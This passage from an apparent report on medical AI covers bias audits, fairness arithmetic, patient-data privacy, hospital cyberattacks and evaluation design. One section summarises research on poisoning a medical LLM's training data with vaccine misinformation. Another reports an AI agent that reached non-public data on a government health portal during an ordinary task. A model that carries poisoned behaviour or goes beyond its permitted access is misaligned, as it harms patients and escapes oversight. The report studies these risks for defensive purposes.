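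Their own audit, published in November 2026, measured this background variation and found no clear bias in the treatment of pain. It covered 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, some of them in several configurations. The prompts either stated the patient's race and sex or suggested them through a name. After correction for the number of tests, none of 1,386 comparisons showed a significant difference, and pain ratings for different groups differed by at most one point on a ten-point scale.

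The results on opioids are less reassuring. In a first study of four models, the researchers could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points between groups, nearly twice the gap between men and women in the emergency study they cite. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same white man received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

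Two other audits from 2026 did find bias, though of very different sizes. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* gave 705 dental X-rays to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Labels for race and sex produced statistically significant changes in the advice, but on graded scales the largest shift was less than 6% of the distance between one category and the next. In a sample of 25,380 recommendations, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

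*Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction* tested GPT-4o in the role of an insurer's reviewer deciding on surgery for tongue cancer. The model was more likely to approve reconstruction with a flap of forearm tissue for white, Asian and better-off patients, and more likely to recommend a simpler skin graft for Black, Hispanic and poorer patients. The patients were invented and GPT-4o is an old general-purpose model, so this doesn't show that any insurer's software behaves the same way.

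The test of ChatGPT Health that found it underestimating some emergencies also varied the patient's race. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that the chatbot recommended too little urgency for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. The difference was not significant, but the data are compatible with anything from 8 percentage points in favour of Black patients to 14 points against them. In one version of the diabetic emergency, the chatbot recommended too little urgency for four of eight Black patients and one of eight white patients. If race made no difference, a gap at least that wide in either direction would still occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. The test therefore did not find racial bias, but it could not rule out a serious amount of it.

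Stating a patient's race probably affects current LLMs less than it affected older ones, at least on the tasks researchers have tested. But an explicit label is the easiest cue for developers to train a model to handle carefully, and patients reveal their background in other ways, including how they describe their symptoms.

### When patients use their own words

*Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) tested whether the way a patient describes an illness affects the diagnosis. An LLM rewrote 1,000 exam cases in three voices: one clinical, one reflecting money and work troubles, and one using family, tradition and bodily metaphors. The researchers then gave all three versions to 12 small open models. The models were wrong in 36.5% of cases with the clinical voice and 46.2% with the other two, a relative increase of 26%.

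In one case, a patient with a form of dementia said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." Eight of 11 models chose a different form, one known for visual hallucinations, apparently because the patient had mentioned them, even though only to deny them. When the case used the clinical wording, "no hallucinations", eight of the 11 chose the right diagnosis.

Telling the models to ignore how the patient spoke barely reduced the gap. Having them rewrite the account as a clinical summary and answer from that roughly halved it, although the summaries sometimes included invented details. The retellings were more than twice as long as the clinical versions and often added facts, so the way the patient spoke may not be the only cause of the gap. Doctors also found the cultural versions the least realistic. Larger models might do better.

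In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested leading LLMs on 2,000 real texts that patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, had sent to their care teams between January 2023 and November 2025. Three doctors reviewed each message and identified a hazard, such as an overdose or a complication of pregnancy, in 165. The researchers told the LLMs to put safety first and to escalate when in doubt. They also tried giving the models similar messages that doctors had already labelled.

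| Share of hazards caught | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted messages | 85% | 82% | 30% |
| Scripted messages, with labelled examples | 100% | 100% | 74% |
| Real messages | 32% | 30% | 2% |
| Real messages, with labelled examples | 26% | 22% | 2% |

A clinic that chose GPT-5.5 based on its results with messages scripted by doctors would expect it to catch nearly every hazard, but it would miss about two thirds of the hazards in real patients' messages. No tool or combination of tools in the study came close to working safely without a doctor. A simple statistical model caught 85.5% of the hazards, but only by flagging 73% of all messages, and flagging that many at random would have caught about 73% of the hazards.

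These results do not prove that the models fail because patients are poor. The study had no messages from better-off patients for comparison, and real messages may be harder to judge than scripted ones, whoever sends them. The scripted set contained only 27 hazards. Language may explain part of the drop, since 59% of the real messages contained colloquialisms, compared with 20% of the scripted ones. The models also had to judge each message without asking questions. Even so, the results are a strong reason to test a triage tool on messages from the people who will use it.

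### Why one test cannot be fair in every way

Even with perfect records, a test can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. Suppose a condition affects 10% of group A and 20% of group B. In both groups, a test catches 80% of cases (its sensitivity), and half of the people it flags have the condition (its positive predictive value). Among people without the condition, the test wrongly flags about 9% in group A and 20% in group B.

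| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 100 | 200 |
| Have the condition and flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Healthy but flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Share of healthy people flagged | 80 of 900 (9%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |

A sick person has the same chance of detection in either group, and a flag means the same thing. Yet a healthy person in group B is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm. This follows from the arithmetic. If *p* is the share of a group with the condition,

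share of healthy people flagged = sensitivity × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − positive predictive value) ÷ positive predictive value.

If sensitivity and positive predictive value are the same in both groups, only *p*, the share of patients with the disease, can differ, so the group with more disease must have the higher rate of false alarms. Developers could reduce group B's rate to 9% by improving the test for that group alone. Group B would then have about 71 false alarms, and 69% of its flags would be correct, compared with 50% in group A, so a flagged patient in group B would be more likely to have the disease than one in group A.

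According to a paper that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint, mathematicians have proved that this conflict is general. A test can have both equal error rates across groups (equalised odds) and results that mean the same thing in each group (calibration) only in special cases, such as when the test is perfect or the condition is equally common in both groups.

### Which measure matters for which use

The right measure of fairness depends on what happens after a patient is flagged, and *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* notes that the harm from errors varies with the setting. When a missed case does far more harm than a false alarm, as with a chatbot that might tell someone having a stroke to go to bed, equal sensitivity across groups should come first. False alarms should count for more when the flag itself can do harm, for example by leading to a risky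 biopsy or marking a patient as a likely drug misuser.

When a doctor uses a risk score to weigh up a treatment, the score must be calibrated for every group of patients. In each group, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk should have the predicted outcome, or the doctor will overtreat one group and undertreat another. Calibration is also the natural test for a score used to ration a scarce service, provided the score predicts the right outcome. The algorithm Obermeyer and colleagues studied was well calibrated for spending but badly calibrated for illness.

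Another measure, demographic parity, requires the test to flag the same share of each group. It rarely suits diagnosis, because diseases are not equally common in all groups. In the example, the test flags 160 people in group A. If it could flag only 160 in group B, it would miss 40 of that group's 200 patients even if every flag were correct. Unequal shares can still be a useful warning, for instance when one group gets far fewer invitations to a screening programme that everyone needs.

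Measures that compare a test's results with patients' diagnoses can mislead when the diagnoses are biased. Suppose doctors have diagnosed only 150 of the 200 cases in group B, and the test finds 120 of these and none of the other 50. Its sensitivity appears to be 80%, the same as in group A, but is actually 60%. Finding the undiagnosed cases would require examining some people whom neither the doctors nor the test had flagged.

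### Where there is no specialist

AI may also narrow gaps in care. An imperfect tool can greatly improve care for someone who would otherwise wait months for a specialist or never see one. The evidence is strongest for image-reading tools, which do a narrow task and don't depend on the patient's language.

In Thailand, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) tested Google's eye-screening software on more than 7,600 people with diabetes at primary care clinics (*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*). The software detected 91% of those whose sight was in danger, while retina specialists detected 85%, and it raised about as many false alarms as they did. In Bangladesh, Qin and colleagues (2021) tested five programs on chest X-rays from nearly 24,000 people, and all five identified likely tuberculosis better than radiologists did.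 The World Health Organization has accepted such software as an alternative to human readers in tuberculosis screening since 2021.

A faster result can also help patients get treatment. In a Rwandan trial of diabetic eye screening by Mathenge and colleagues (2022), 51.5% of people who got an immediate result from AI went to their referral appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited several days for a human reader's report. The trial did not measure whether patients kept their sight.

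Poor conditions in clinics can reduce these gains. In an earlier study of Google's software in Thai clinics (Beede et al., 2020), the software rejected 21% of the first 1,838 photographs as too poor to assess, often because nurses had taken them in badly lit rooms. Patients whose photographs were rejected might then have to travel to a specialist even if their eyes were healthy.

Most evidence on LLMs from poorer countries concerns the quality of their advice. The Kenyan trial of GPT-4o found better treatment plans but no clear improvement in patients' recovery. In *How good are large language models at supporting frontline healthcare workers in low-resource settings* (2025), experts rated written answers from five LLMs and local clinicians to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. All five LLMs scored higher than the clinicians, even in Kinyarwanda, the national language, in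 which they did slightly worse than in English. The study did not follow up patients.

In *Better to Ask in English*, Jin and colleagues (2024) found that older AI models answered health questions correctly about 18% less often in Spanish, Chinese and Hindi than in English. They tested GPT-3.5 and a small medical model, so the gap may be much narrower now, particularly in widely spoken languages.

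Models built for languages other than English can have their own biases. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese LLMs and found differences by sex, ethnicity, income and insurance. One of them, Qwen, suggested that women needed less pain medication than men. Tests on English-language models would not have revealed this, so each country needs to test the models its patients and clinicians use, in the languages they speak.

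## Are patients' data and hospital systems safe?

Developers need detailed patient records to build an AI tool and check it for bias. Records also reach AI companies in less planned ways, when a clinician pastes notes into a chatbot or a patient connects an app. How well the records are protected depends on who holds each copy.

The main US health-privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), binds health insurers, companies that process claims, nearly all doctors and hospitals, and the contractors that handle patient data for them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds almost any organisation that handles data about identifiable people in the EU. These organisations may use health data only with explicit consent or on certain other grounds, such as medical care or research.

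| | Who holds the data | US law | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital trains a model on its records | The hospital, often with a contractor | HIPAA covers both until the hospital de-identifies the records | GDPR covers both unless nobody could reasonably identify the patients |
| A clinician pastes notes into a personal chatbot account | The hospital and the chatbot company | HIPAA covers the hospital but not the company | GDPR covers both |
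| A person links records to a consumer app | The clinic, the app company and usually an intermediary | HIPAA covers the clinic; consumer-protection law and some state laws cover the others | GDPR covers all of them |

### A hospital trains a model

A US hospital can use its own records to improve its services without asking patients. For research, it usually needs their permission or a waiver from a review board. HIPAA no longer covers the records once the hospital has de-identified them, usually by deleting 18 kinds of detail, including names, exact dates and most of the postcode. The hospital may then sell them to an AI developer without telling the patients.

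Patients cannot sue under HIPAA itself. In 2023, a US appeals court rejected a patient's case against the University of Chicago and Google over shared hospital records, because the patient had not shown any harm from the sharing.

The GDPR still applies to patient records after names are replaced with codes if the organisation holding them could reasonably identify the patients. From 2029, a newer regulation, the European Health Data Space, will let developers apply to train algorithms on health records inside secure computer systems. Patients will be able to opt out.

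Research projects sometimes break the rules by accident. Loma Linda University Health (2026) told patients that a file had been uploaded to an outside AI platform in May 2026 during an approved study. The file may have included birth dates, record numbers and details of orthopaedic care. Stempniak (2026) reports in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* that people at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York entered imaging patients' diagnoses and treatment plans into AI tools, against the institution's policy. Both institutions asked for the data to be deleted, and Weill Cornell found no sign of misuse.

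### A clinician pastes in notes

An employee at a mental health facility run by Washington State used a personal ChatGPT account to draft case summaries that included patients' names, diagnoses and medicines. The state wrote to 12 families (葉, 2026, *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料*). In October 2026, Johns Hopkins alerted 3,182 patients that a worker had uploaded data to an unapproved AI tool (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*).

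HIPAA, the US health privacy law, lets a hospital send patient data to an AI company that has signed a contract to follow HIPAA's rules. Personal chatbot accounts aren't covered by such a contract, so if an employee uploads patient data through one, the hospital has to investigate and usually notify the patients. HIPAA does not require the chatbot company to delete its copy. In the EU, the company has its own duties under the GDPR, but the hospital may not learn of the upload in time to prevent harm.

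Unapproved use of AI tools seems to be common. 葉 cites a survey in which 40% of hospital staff had come across colleagues using them and 20% admitted using one, though not necessarily with patient data. Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, describes a survey of 250 health security and AI officials for Imprivata, a company that sells digital security. In that survey, 72% said that AI tools or agents (AI systems that can carry out tasks by themselves) were being deployed without formal approval.

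Data can also leak without anyone pasting it into an AI tool. Bettelheim describes a 2024 incident in Ontario in which an AI note-taker joined a meeting of hospital doctors through an old calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

### A person links an app

According to the privacy association IAPP, five companies launched AI health products for consumers between January and March 2026, and most of these products can connect to medical records through intermediaries. With the user's permission, a company called b.well fetches the records for ChatGPT Health.

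HIPAA does not cover OpenAI's copy of a patient's medical records, because OpenAI is neither a health provider nor an insurer and is not working for one, as JD Supra's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health, Connecting Medical Records to Conversational AI* explains. The sensitivity of the data makes no difference. The law does apply if a hospital buys a chatbot from OpenAI under a HIPAA contract.

A lawyer quoted in EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026) warned that records shared with ChatGPT Health lose their HIPAA protection, and that OpenAI is then bound only by its own promises, which it can change. The clinic's copy remains protected, however, and the promises have some legal force because the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that break them. In 2023, it fined the drug-discount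 company GoodRx $1.5 million over its sharing of users' health information with advertisers. Some states go further. Washington, for example, requires companies to get consent before they collect or share health data beyond what a requested service needs.

OpenAI promises to encrypt health data, delete chats within 30 days if the user asks, and not use the data to train its models, according to CyberScoop. But a court can override a promise to delete. In 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case. The order ended later that year.

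In the EU, the GDPR would cover both the app company and the intermediary. Users could withdraw their consent and ask for their data to be erased, and regulators could fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT Health in the EU when it launched.

### Identifying people in records without names

A medical record without a name can still identify the patient. Suppose a newspaper reports that a 61-year-old man from a small town went to hospital after a motorcycle crash. If only one record in a data set matches that description, anyone who finds it can also read about his illnesses.

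In *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data*, Sweeney (2013) tested whether news reports could be used to identify patients in hospital records that the state sold without names for $50. Of 81 news reports about people who had gone to hospital, 35 (43%) matched exactly one record.

Those records included full postcodes, which hospitals normally have to remove under HIPAA's de-identification rules. When Kwok and Lafky (2011) tried to identify patients in 15,000 records that met the HIPAA standard, they succeeded with only two (*Harder Than You Think*). Proper de-identification therefore helps a great deal. But both studies are old, and far more personal information is now available to match against such records. Doctors' notes are also harder to de-identify than a table of codes, because an identifying detail can appear anywhere in them.

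### Can a model reveal its training data?

An LLM learns by predicting the next word in its training text. It usually picks up general patterns, but it may memorise a passage that appears many times or is very unusual, and can then reproduce it word for word.

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) showed that GPT-2, an early LLM, could reproduce text from its training data. They generated a large amount of text, selected 1,800 samples that looked like possible copies, and confirmed that 604 contained memorised text. Some included people's names and contact details. Because the researchers selected suspicious samples, the one-third rate does not apply to the model's output as a whole.

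In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021), Lehman, Jain and colleagues tested a small language model trained on hospital notes, rather than on public web pages like GPT-2. Using simple methods, they could not meaningfully connect patients' names with their illnesses, but they warned that better methods might. Current models are larger, and larger models tend to memorise more, so this result is only mildly reassuring about them.

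A hospital therefore cannot assume that a model is safe to publish just because the patient records are not released with it. European data-protection regulators concluded in December 2024 that models trained on personal data are not automatically anonymous and must be assessed case by case. Developers can reduce the risk of a model revealing patient data by removing duplicate text from the training data. They can also add random noise during training, which limits the influence of any one patient's record but can make the model less accurate.

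### False text that changes medical advice

False text in an LLM's training data can make its medical advice worse. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model produced 4.8% more harmful content when vaccine misinformation replaced 0.001% of its training text.

That is a modest increase, but a hospital that checked only standard medical benchmarks would have missed it, because the corrupted models scored as well as clean ones. Comparing the models' answers with a database of established medical facts caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The experiment used models the researchers built themselves, so it does not show that anyone has corrupted a model in use.

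False text in the documents a model uses to answer a question can also lead to wrong answers. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) gave six LLMs 300 vignettes, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test that does not exist (*Multi-model assurance analysis*). Depending on the model, 50% to 82% of the answers repeated or elaborated on the invented detail. A prompt warning about possible errors cut the average from 66% to 44%. These models are now old, and newer ones may make this mistake less often.

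False information can also enter a record by accident. If an AI scribe adds a made-up finding to a note and the doctor signs the note, another model may present the finding as fact when it later summarises the record.

### Attacks that disrupted care

Hospitals are frequent targets of ransomware, which locks an organisation's computers until it pays. The FBI recorded 460 such attacks on US health care in 2025, more than on any other critical sector, according to Think Global Health's *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest*.

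Fewer attacks are known to have affected patients' care. *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022* (Van Alstin, 2026) describes a count based on news reports and hospitals' statements. Of the 65 attacks, 58 forced staff to work on paper, 28 delayed treatment or appointments, and 26 diverted ambulances. The true number is higher, because hospitals do not have to report disrupted care. The count also leaves out attacks on suppliers, such as the 2024 attack on the payment company Change Healthcare, which exposed the data of about 190 million people.

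There were 21 of these attacks in 2023, 13 in 2024, 12 in 2025 and eight in the first nine months of 2026, a rate of about 11 a year. The count had therefore not surged by September 2026.

Several more hospitals diverted patients that autumn. In October, a cyberattack made the University of New Mexico's health system divert ambulances for about two hours and suspend outpatient surgery for the rest of the day (Greig, 2026, *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack*). The system has the state's only top-level trauma centre. The same month, a cyberattack on a small Nebraska hospital diverted critical patients (DysruptionHub, 2026, *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska*). In November, a New Hampshire hospital diverted ambulances during a suspected cyberattack (Topping, 2026, *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire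 diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident*). None of these reports establishes that the attackers used AI.

Attacks can also affect patients at neighbouring hospitals. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) studied two emergency departments near hospitals hit by ransomware in 2021 (*Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*). Compared with the weeks before the attack, ambulance arrivals rose by 35%, confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47, and more patients left without being seen.

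### What is known about AI-assisted attacks

The FBI has said that attackers are using AI against health care organisations, but it has not publicly linked this to harm to patients. Its warning of 5 December 2026 described AI-assisted campaigns against critical sectors since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI also said attackers had used an automated hacking tool called ARTEX since at least August. Skinner writes that the FBI listed health care among the targets, but does not name any hospitals.

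John Riggi argues in his Think Global Health article that AI is worsening the threat by helping attackers find weaknesses faster. That is plausible, but he does not identify a hospital where an AI-assisted attack delayed care. Such a case could easily go unrecognised, because a hospital may never learn what tools the attackers used.

In a confirmed breach in June 2026, an OpenAI agent doing health research accessed non-public data on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). The breach shows that an agent can break into a health system while doing an ordinary task, although this was not a criminal attack on a hospital.

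### Recommended defences

Most of the recommended defences are the same whether or not the attacker uses AI. The FBI advises organisations to fix known weaknesses, watch for suspicious network activity and block unauthorised access. The US health department's voluntary goals for hospitals include a second proof of identity at login, staff training and a plan for continuing to work during an attack. Such a plan matters because most of the attacks in Van Alstin's report forced staff to go back to paper.

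*FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI also recommends automatic containment of AI-driven attacks and human approval of payments. Automatic containment can stop an attack faster than staff could, but in a hospital a false alarm might cut off equipment that a patient needs. Hospitals would have to decide in advance which systems the software may disconnect.

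Suppliers need the same attention. The American Hospital Association (2025) says that more than 80% of stolen patient records came from suppliers and other organisations outside hospitals. The association has an interest in pointing this out, but the Change Healthcare attack shows how much data one supplier can lose.

To keep staff from pasting records into public chatbots, hospitals can offer approved tools as well as ban the others. Fox and Whetstine (2026), the leaders of USA Health in Alabama, did both in a message that listed the AI tools already available and told staff not to upload patient data to unapproved ones. Sean Kelly, Imprivata's chief medical officer, told Bettelheim that hospitals should give AI agents access only for a particular task and a limited time. An agent that books appointments then could not change a prescription, even if someone tricked it into trying.

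## How should a medical AI be tested before and after it is put to use?

No single test can show that a medical AI is safe and useful, because the AI can fail in many unrelated ways. It may lack medical knowledge, misunderstand patients' wording, work badly at a new hospital or give good advice that people don't follow.

Imagine an LLM that reads the messages patients send to their clinic. It moves the urgent ones to the top of the nurses' queue and drafts a reply to each, which a nurse corrects and sends. The developer hopes to sell it to a group of clinics that receives 10,000 messages a month, about 100 of which describe something dangerous.

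### From benchmark to launch

The cheapest test is a benchmark of invented messages for which doctors have already agreed on the right answers. Within hours, it can expose gaps in medical knowledge and show which of several models to build on. LLMs can answer the same question differently each time, so *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) suggests running each case several times. It also suggests testing a locked version of the model, one that doesn't change during the study.

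A high benchmark score can be misleading if the test questions were in the model's training data, or if the scoring rewards lucky guesses. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, gave GPT-5 only roughly the first 40 words of difficult published cases, which typically run to more than 1,000 words. Its list of ten possible diagnoses included the right one in 42% of cases, but it put the right one first in only 12%. A benchmark that gives credit when any of ten guesses is right is therefore a poor test of whether a model can use the details of a case.

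Next, the developer should watch nurses use the tool to handle messages that patients write in their own words. This stage matters because, in the Oxford trial, benchmark scores did not predict how well people did with chatbots. The developer can also plant wrong urgency ratings to see how many the nurses catch.

External validation uses real messages from clinics that played no part in building the tool. Real messages matter because the LLMs that Basu and colleagues tested caught far fewer hazards in them than in scripted ones. The messages should be consecutive, because a hand-picked set tends to leave out the ambiguous ones. The test must also hide anything written after the message, such as a nurse's reply of "please come in today", because the tool can copy the nurse's judgement. The developer should report results separately by age, sex and ethnicity.

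During silent running, the tool processes live messages but nobody sees its output. This shows how many messages it would flag each day and how often it would fail because of an outage or a missing field. It also gives a cleaner measure of accuracy, since nurses cannot prevent an emergency in response to a flag they never see. However, the tool may spot a real emergency that the nurses have overlooked. A doctor could review the hidden flags at the end of each day, though acting on them would make the measurement less clean.

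Even a tool that passes all these tests may not help anyone if nurses ignore its flags or would have spotted the same messages themselves. The clinics need a randomised trial to find out whether it helps.

Several checklists set out what researchers should report. For randomised trials, CONSORT-AI includes the version of the software tested, how staff used its output and what errors it made. SPIRIT-AI covers the plans for such trials, DECIDE-AI covers small early studies in live care, and TRIPOD-LLM covers studies of language models. Following a checklist does not correct a badly designed study, but it makes the weaknesses easier to see.

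Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, describe a similar sequence. They sensibly advise developers and clinicians to agree on pass marks for each stage based on the risks of the particular use. But most of the team work for Google, which develops such models, and their three methods (benchmarks, AI judges and expert review) all grade the model's output. They treat tracking patients' health as a long-term ideal, though the effect on patients matters most for a tool that decides whose message a nurse reads first.

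The table matches the main risks to the tests most likely to reveal them.

| Risk | Test most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|
| The model lacks medical knowledge | Benchmark |
| Patients leave out crucial facts | Tests with real users |
| Staff accept wrong advice | Experiment with planted errors |
| The tool fails at a new site or for one group of patients | External validation, with results for each group |
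| There are too many false alarms, or live data are missing | Silent running |
| Patients do no better | Randomised trial |
| Bills rise without better care | Randomised trial that also records costs |
| Staff lose skills | Regular sessions without the tool |
| Accuracy declines over time | Monitoring |
| The tool causes rare but serious harm | Incident reports from many hospitals |

### Who marks the answers?

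An urgency rating is easy to check once doctors have agreed on the right one, but draft replies are harder to mark because many replies could be acceptable. The usual solution is to have physicians score them. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies that used human scorers. The panels generally had five members or fewer, most often clinicians from a single specialty. The studies also defined basic terms such as "accuracy" differently, so a score of 4 out of 5 in one may mean something different in another.

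HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, lets many tests reuse the same physicians' judgement. For 5,000 conversations, 262 physicians wrote criteria that a good or bad answer would meet, each worth between −10 and +10 points. An LLM, GPT-4.1, then checks which criteria an answer meets. The score is

points earned ÷ total of all the positive points available.

OpenAI's HealthBench scores a model's replies to health questions against a list of criteria, each worth positive or negative points. For a patient whose chest has felt tight since the morning, a reply might earn 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance and 5 for asking about breathlessness, and lose 8 for suggesting an indigestion tablet first. A reply that recommends both the ambulance and the tablet, but doesn't ask about breathlessness, scores (10 − 8) ÷ 15, or 13%. GPT-4.1 judges whether each criterion is met. On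 a sample of criteria, OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 matched physicians' verdicts better than the average physician did in five of seven themes. But OpenAI built both the benchmark and the judge, and it also uses HealthBench to test its own models.

Buckley and colleagues independently measured agreement between physicians and AI models, using 9,217 scores that physicians had given in seven published studies. They had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 mark the same answers with the same instructions.

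| Task | Agreement between physicians | Best LLM judge's agreement with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing difficult published cases | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Written reasoning about teaching cases | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Emergency department cases | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Diagnostic reasoning, marked out of 19 | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| Decisions about treatment | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

The best judge varied from task to task, and a poor choice could change the result of a test. On the task marked out of 19, physicians and Gemini both gave the answers an average of 74%, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. If the pass mark were 70%, the answers would pass when judged by Gemini but fail when judged by GPT-5 or Claude.

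Buckley and colleagues' own method, PrecepTron, trains a smaller open model to mark as a particular group of physicians would. It needs only 2 to 46 scored cases for each task. On the task marked out of 19, training on 93 answers to two cases raised the model's agreement with physicians from 46% to 61%. On three of the five tasks, the model agreed with physicians at least as well as they agreed with each other. It also reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies without new human marking. It can run on a hospital's own computers, so patients' data need not leave the hospital.

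A judge trained in this way also learns the physicians' mistakes. High agreement can also be misleading when most answers deserve the same mark. On the emergency cases, training raised PrecepTron's simple agreement with physicians, but its agreement corrected for chance fell from 0.68 to 0.60, where 1 is perfect.

Another option is a jury of models. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026), in *No-Harm-Jury*, had five models score answers for seven kinds of harm and used the middle score for each. The scores varied widely, with one model scoring social harm at about twice the jury's average and another scoring factual errors at less than half the average. Using the middle score guards against one or two models with unusual scores, but not against a mistake that most of them share. One of the five models had also written the answers being scored.

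McKinney and colleagues advise using a judge from a different model family to guard against self-preference, although Buckley and colleagues found no consistent sign of it on four tasks. Either way, physicians should grade a sample of the same answers, and the developer should compare how closely the judge agrees with the physicians to how closely the physicians agree with one another.

### Why trials of deaths and admissions are so large

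Suppose that 0.4% of patients die or go into hospital after contacting a clinic, and a tool lowers this to 0.3%. The number of patients needed in each arm of a trial is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With rates of 0.004 and 0.003, the answer is about 55,000 in each arm, or 110,000 in all.

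A trial this large is necessary because the effect has to stand out from chance variation in a small number of events.

| Patients in each arm | Expected events without the tool | Expected events with the tool | Expected gap | Typical chance variation in the gap | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 6 | 13% |
| 20,000 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 12 | 39% |
| 55,000 | 220 | 165 | 55 | 20 | 80% |

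The Kenyan researchers estimated that detecting a modest effect on rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, which is close to this total, but even that might be too few. In their trial, 0.37% of patients without the AI and 0.30% of those with it died or were admitted to hospital. If those were the true rates, a trial would need about 107,000 patients in each arm, because detecting a slightly smaller difference takes many more patients.

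A trial needs even more patients if it assigns the tool to clinicians rather than to individual patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The sample must grow by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of patients per clinician and *ρ* measures how similar their results are. The Kenyan trial had about 94 patients per clinical officer. If *ρ* were 0.01, an invented but plausible figure, the required sample would grow from 55,000 to about 106,000.

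A larger trial needs more clinicians, not just more patients per clinician. At the same *ρ*, the trial's 103 officers could never provide more information than about 10,300 independent patients would, however many people they treated.

One way to make the task easier is to study people at higher risk. If the tool lowered the rate from 4% to 3%, a trial would need only about 5,300 patients in each arm. The Taiwanese trial of heart-tracing alerts could detect a fall in deaths among about 16,000 people partly because about 4% of the control group died. But a result in very ill patients may not apply to everyone else.

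Researchers can also pool smaller trials if they measure the same outcomes and test similar tools, though this may still not provide enough data. When Ein Alshaeba and colleagues combined seven trials of sepsis alerts, the effect on deaths remained uncertain.

A staggered rollout in random order, like the one in the Saudi sepsis trial, can include every patient in a health system, but researchers have to adjust for anything else that changes during that time.

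Trials that measure intermediate outcomes need far fewer patients. If a tool raised the share of appropriate treatment plans from 70% to 80%, about 290 patients in each arm would be enough, before allowing for clustering. But in the Kenyan trial, treatment plans improved while patients' recovery did not clearly improve. An intermediate outcome is a good substitute only if other research has shown that improving it also improves health.

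### Does slow testing cost lives?

If a tool works, some patients it could have saved may die while waiting for it. In a health service with a million patients a year, a year's delay in cutting the rate of deaths and admissions from 0.4% to 0.3% would mean 1,000 more of these events. But the tools with the largest benefits are the quickest to test. Confirming that a tool halves a death rate of 4% would take only about 1,100 patients in each arm of a trial.

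For smaller benefits, the answer depends on how likely the tool is to work and how long the result stays valid. Suppose it has a 30% chance of preventing 1,000 deaths or admissions a year, a 10% chance of causing 1,000, and a 60% chance of making no difference. Launching it everywhere would prevent 200 a year on average. The service could instead give it to a random half of its clinics for a year, then extend it to the rest if it works and withdraw it if it doesn't. That would prevent 100 on average in the first year and 300 in each later year. Both policies would prevent an average of 400 over two years, but testing first would prevent 100 more over three.

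If the developer replaces the model every year with one so different that the trial has to start again, testing would prevent 100 events a year, compared with 200 for an immediate launch. This is a serious objection to year-long trials of LLMs, but it is also a reason to run faster ones. A service with a million patients a year sees 110,000 in about six weeks, though clustering and follow-up would make the trial longer.

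These probabilities are invented. The evidence needed should also depend on what care patients would get without the tool. A tool for people who would otherwise see no clinician needs less evidence than one that changes care that already works. Launching a tool without a trial can also make it harder to test later, because hospitals that rely on it may be unwilling to switch it off for a comparison, as Wong and colleagues found with the Epic Sepsis Model.

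### What to watch after launch

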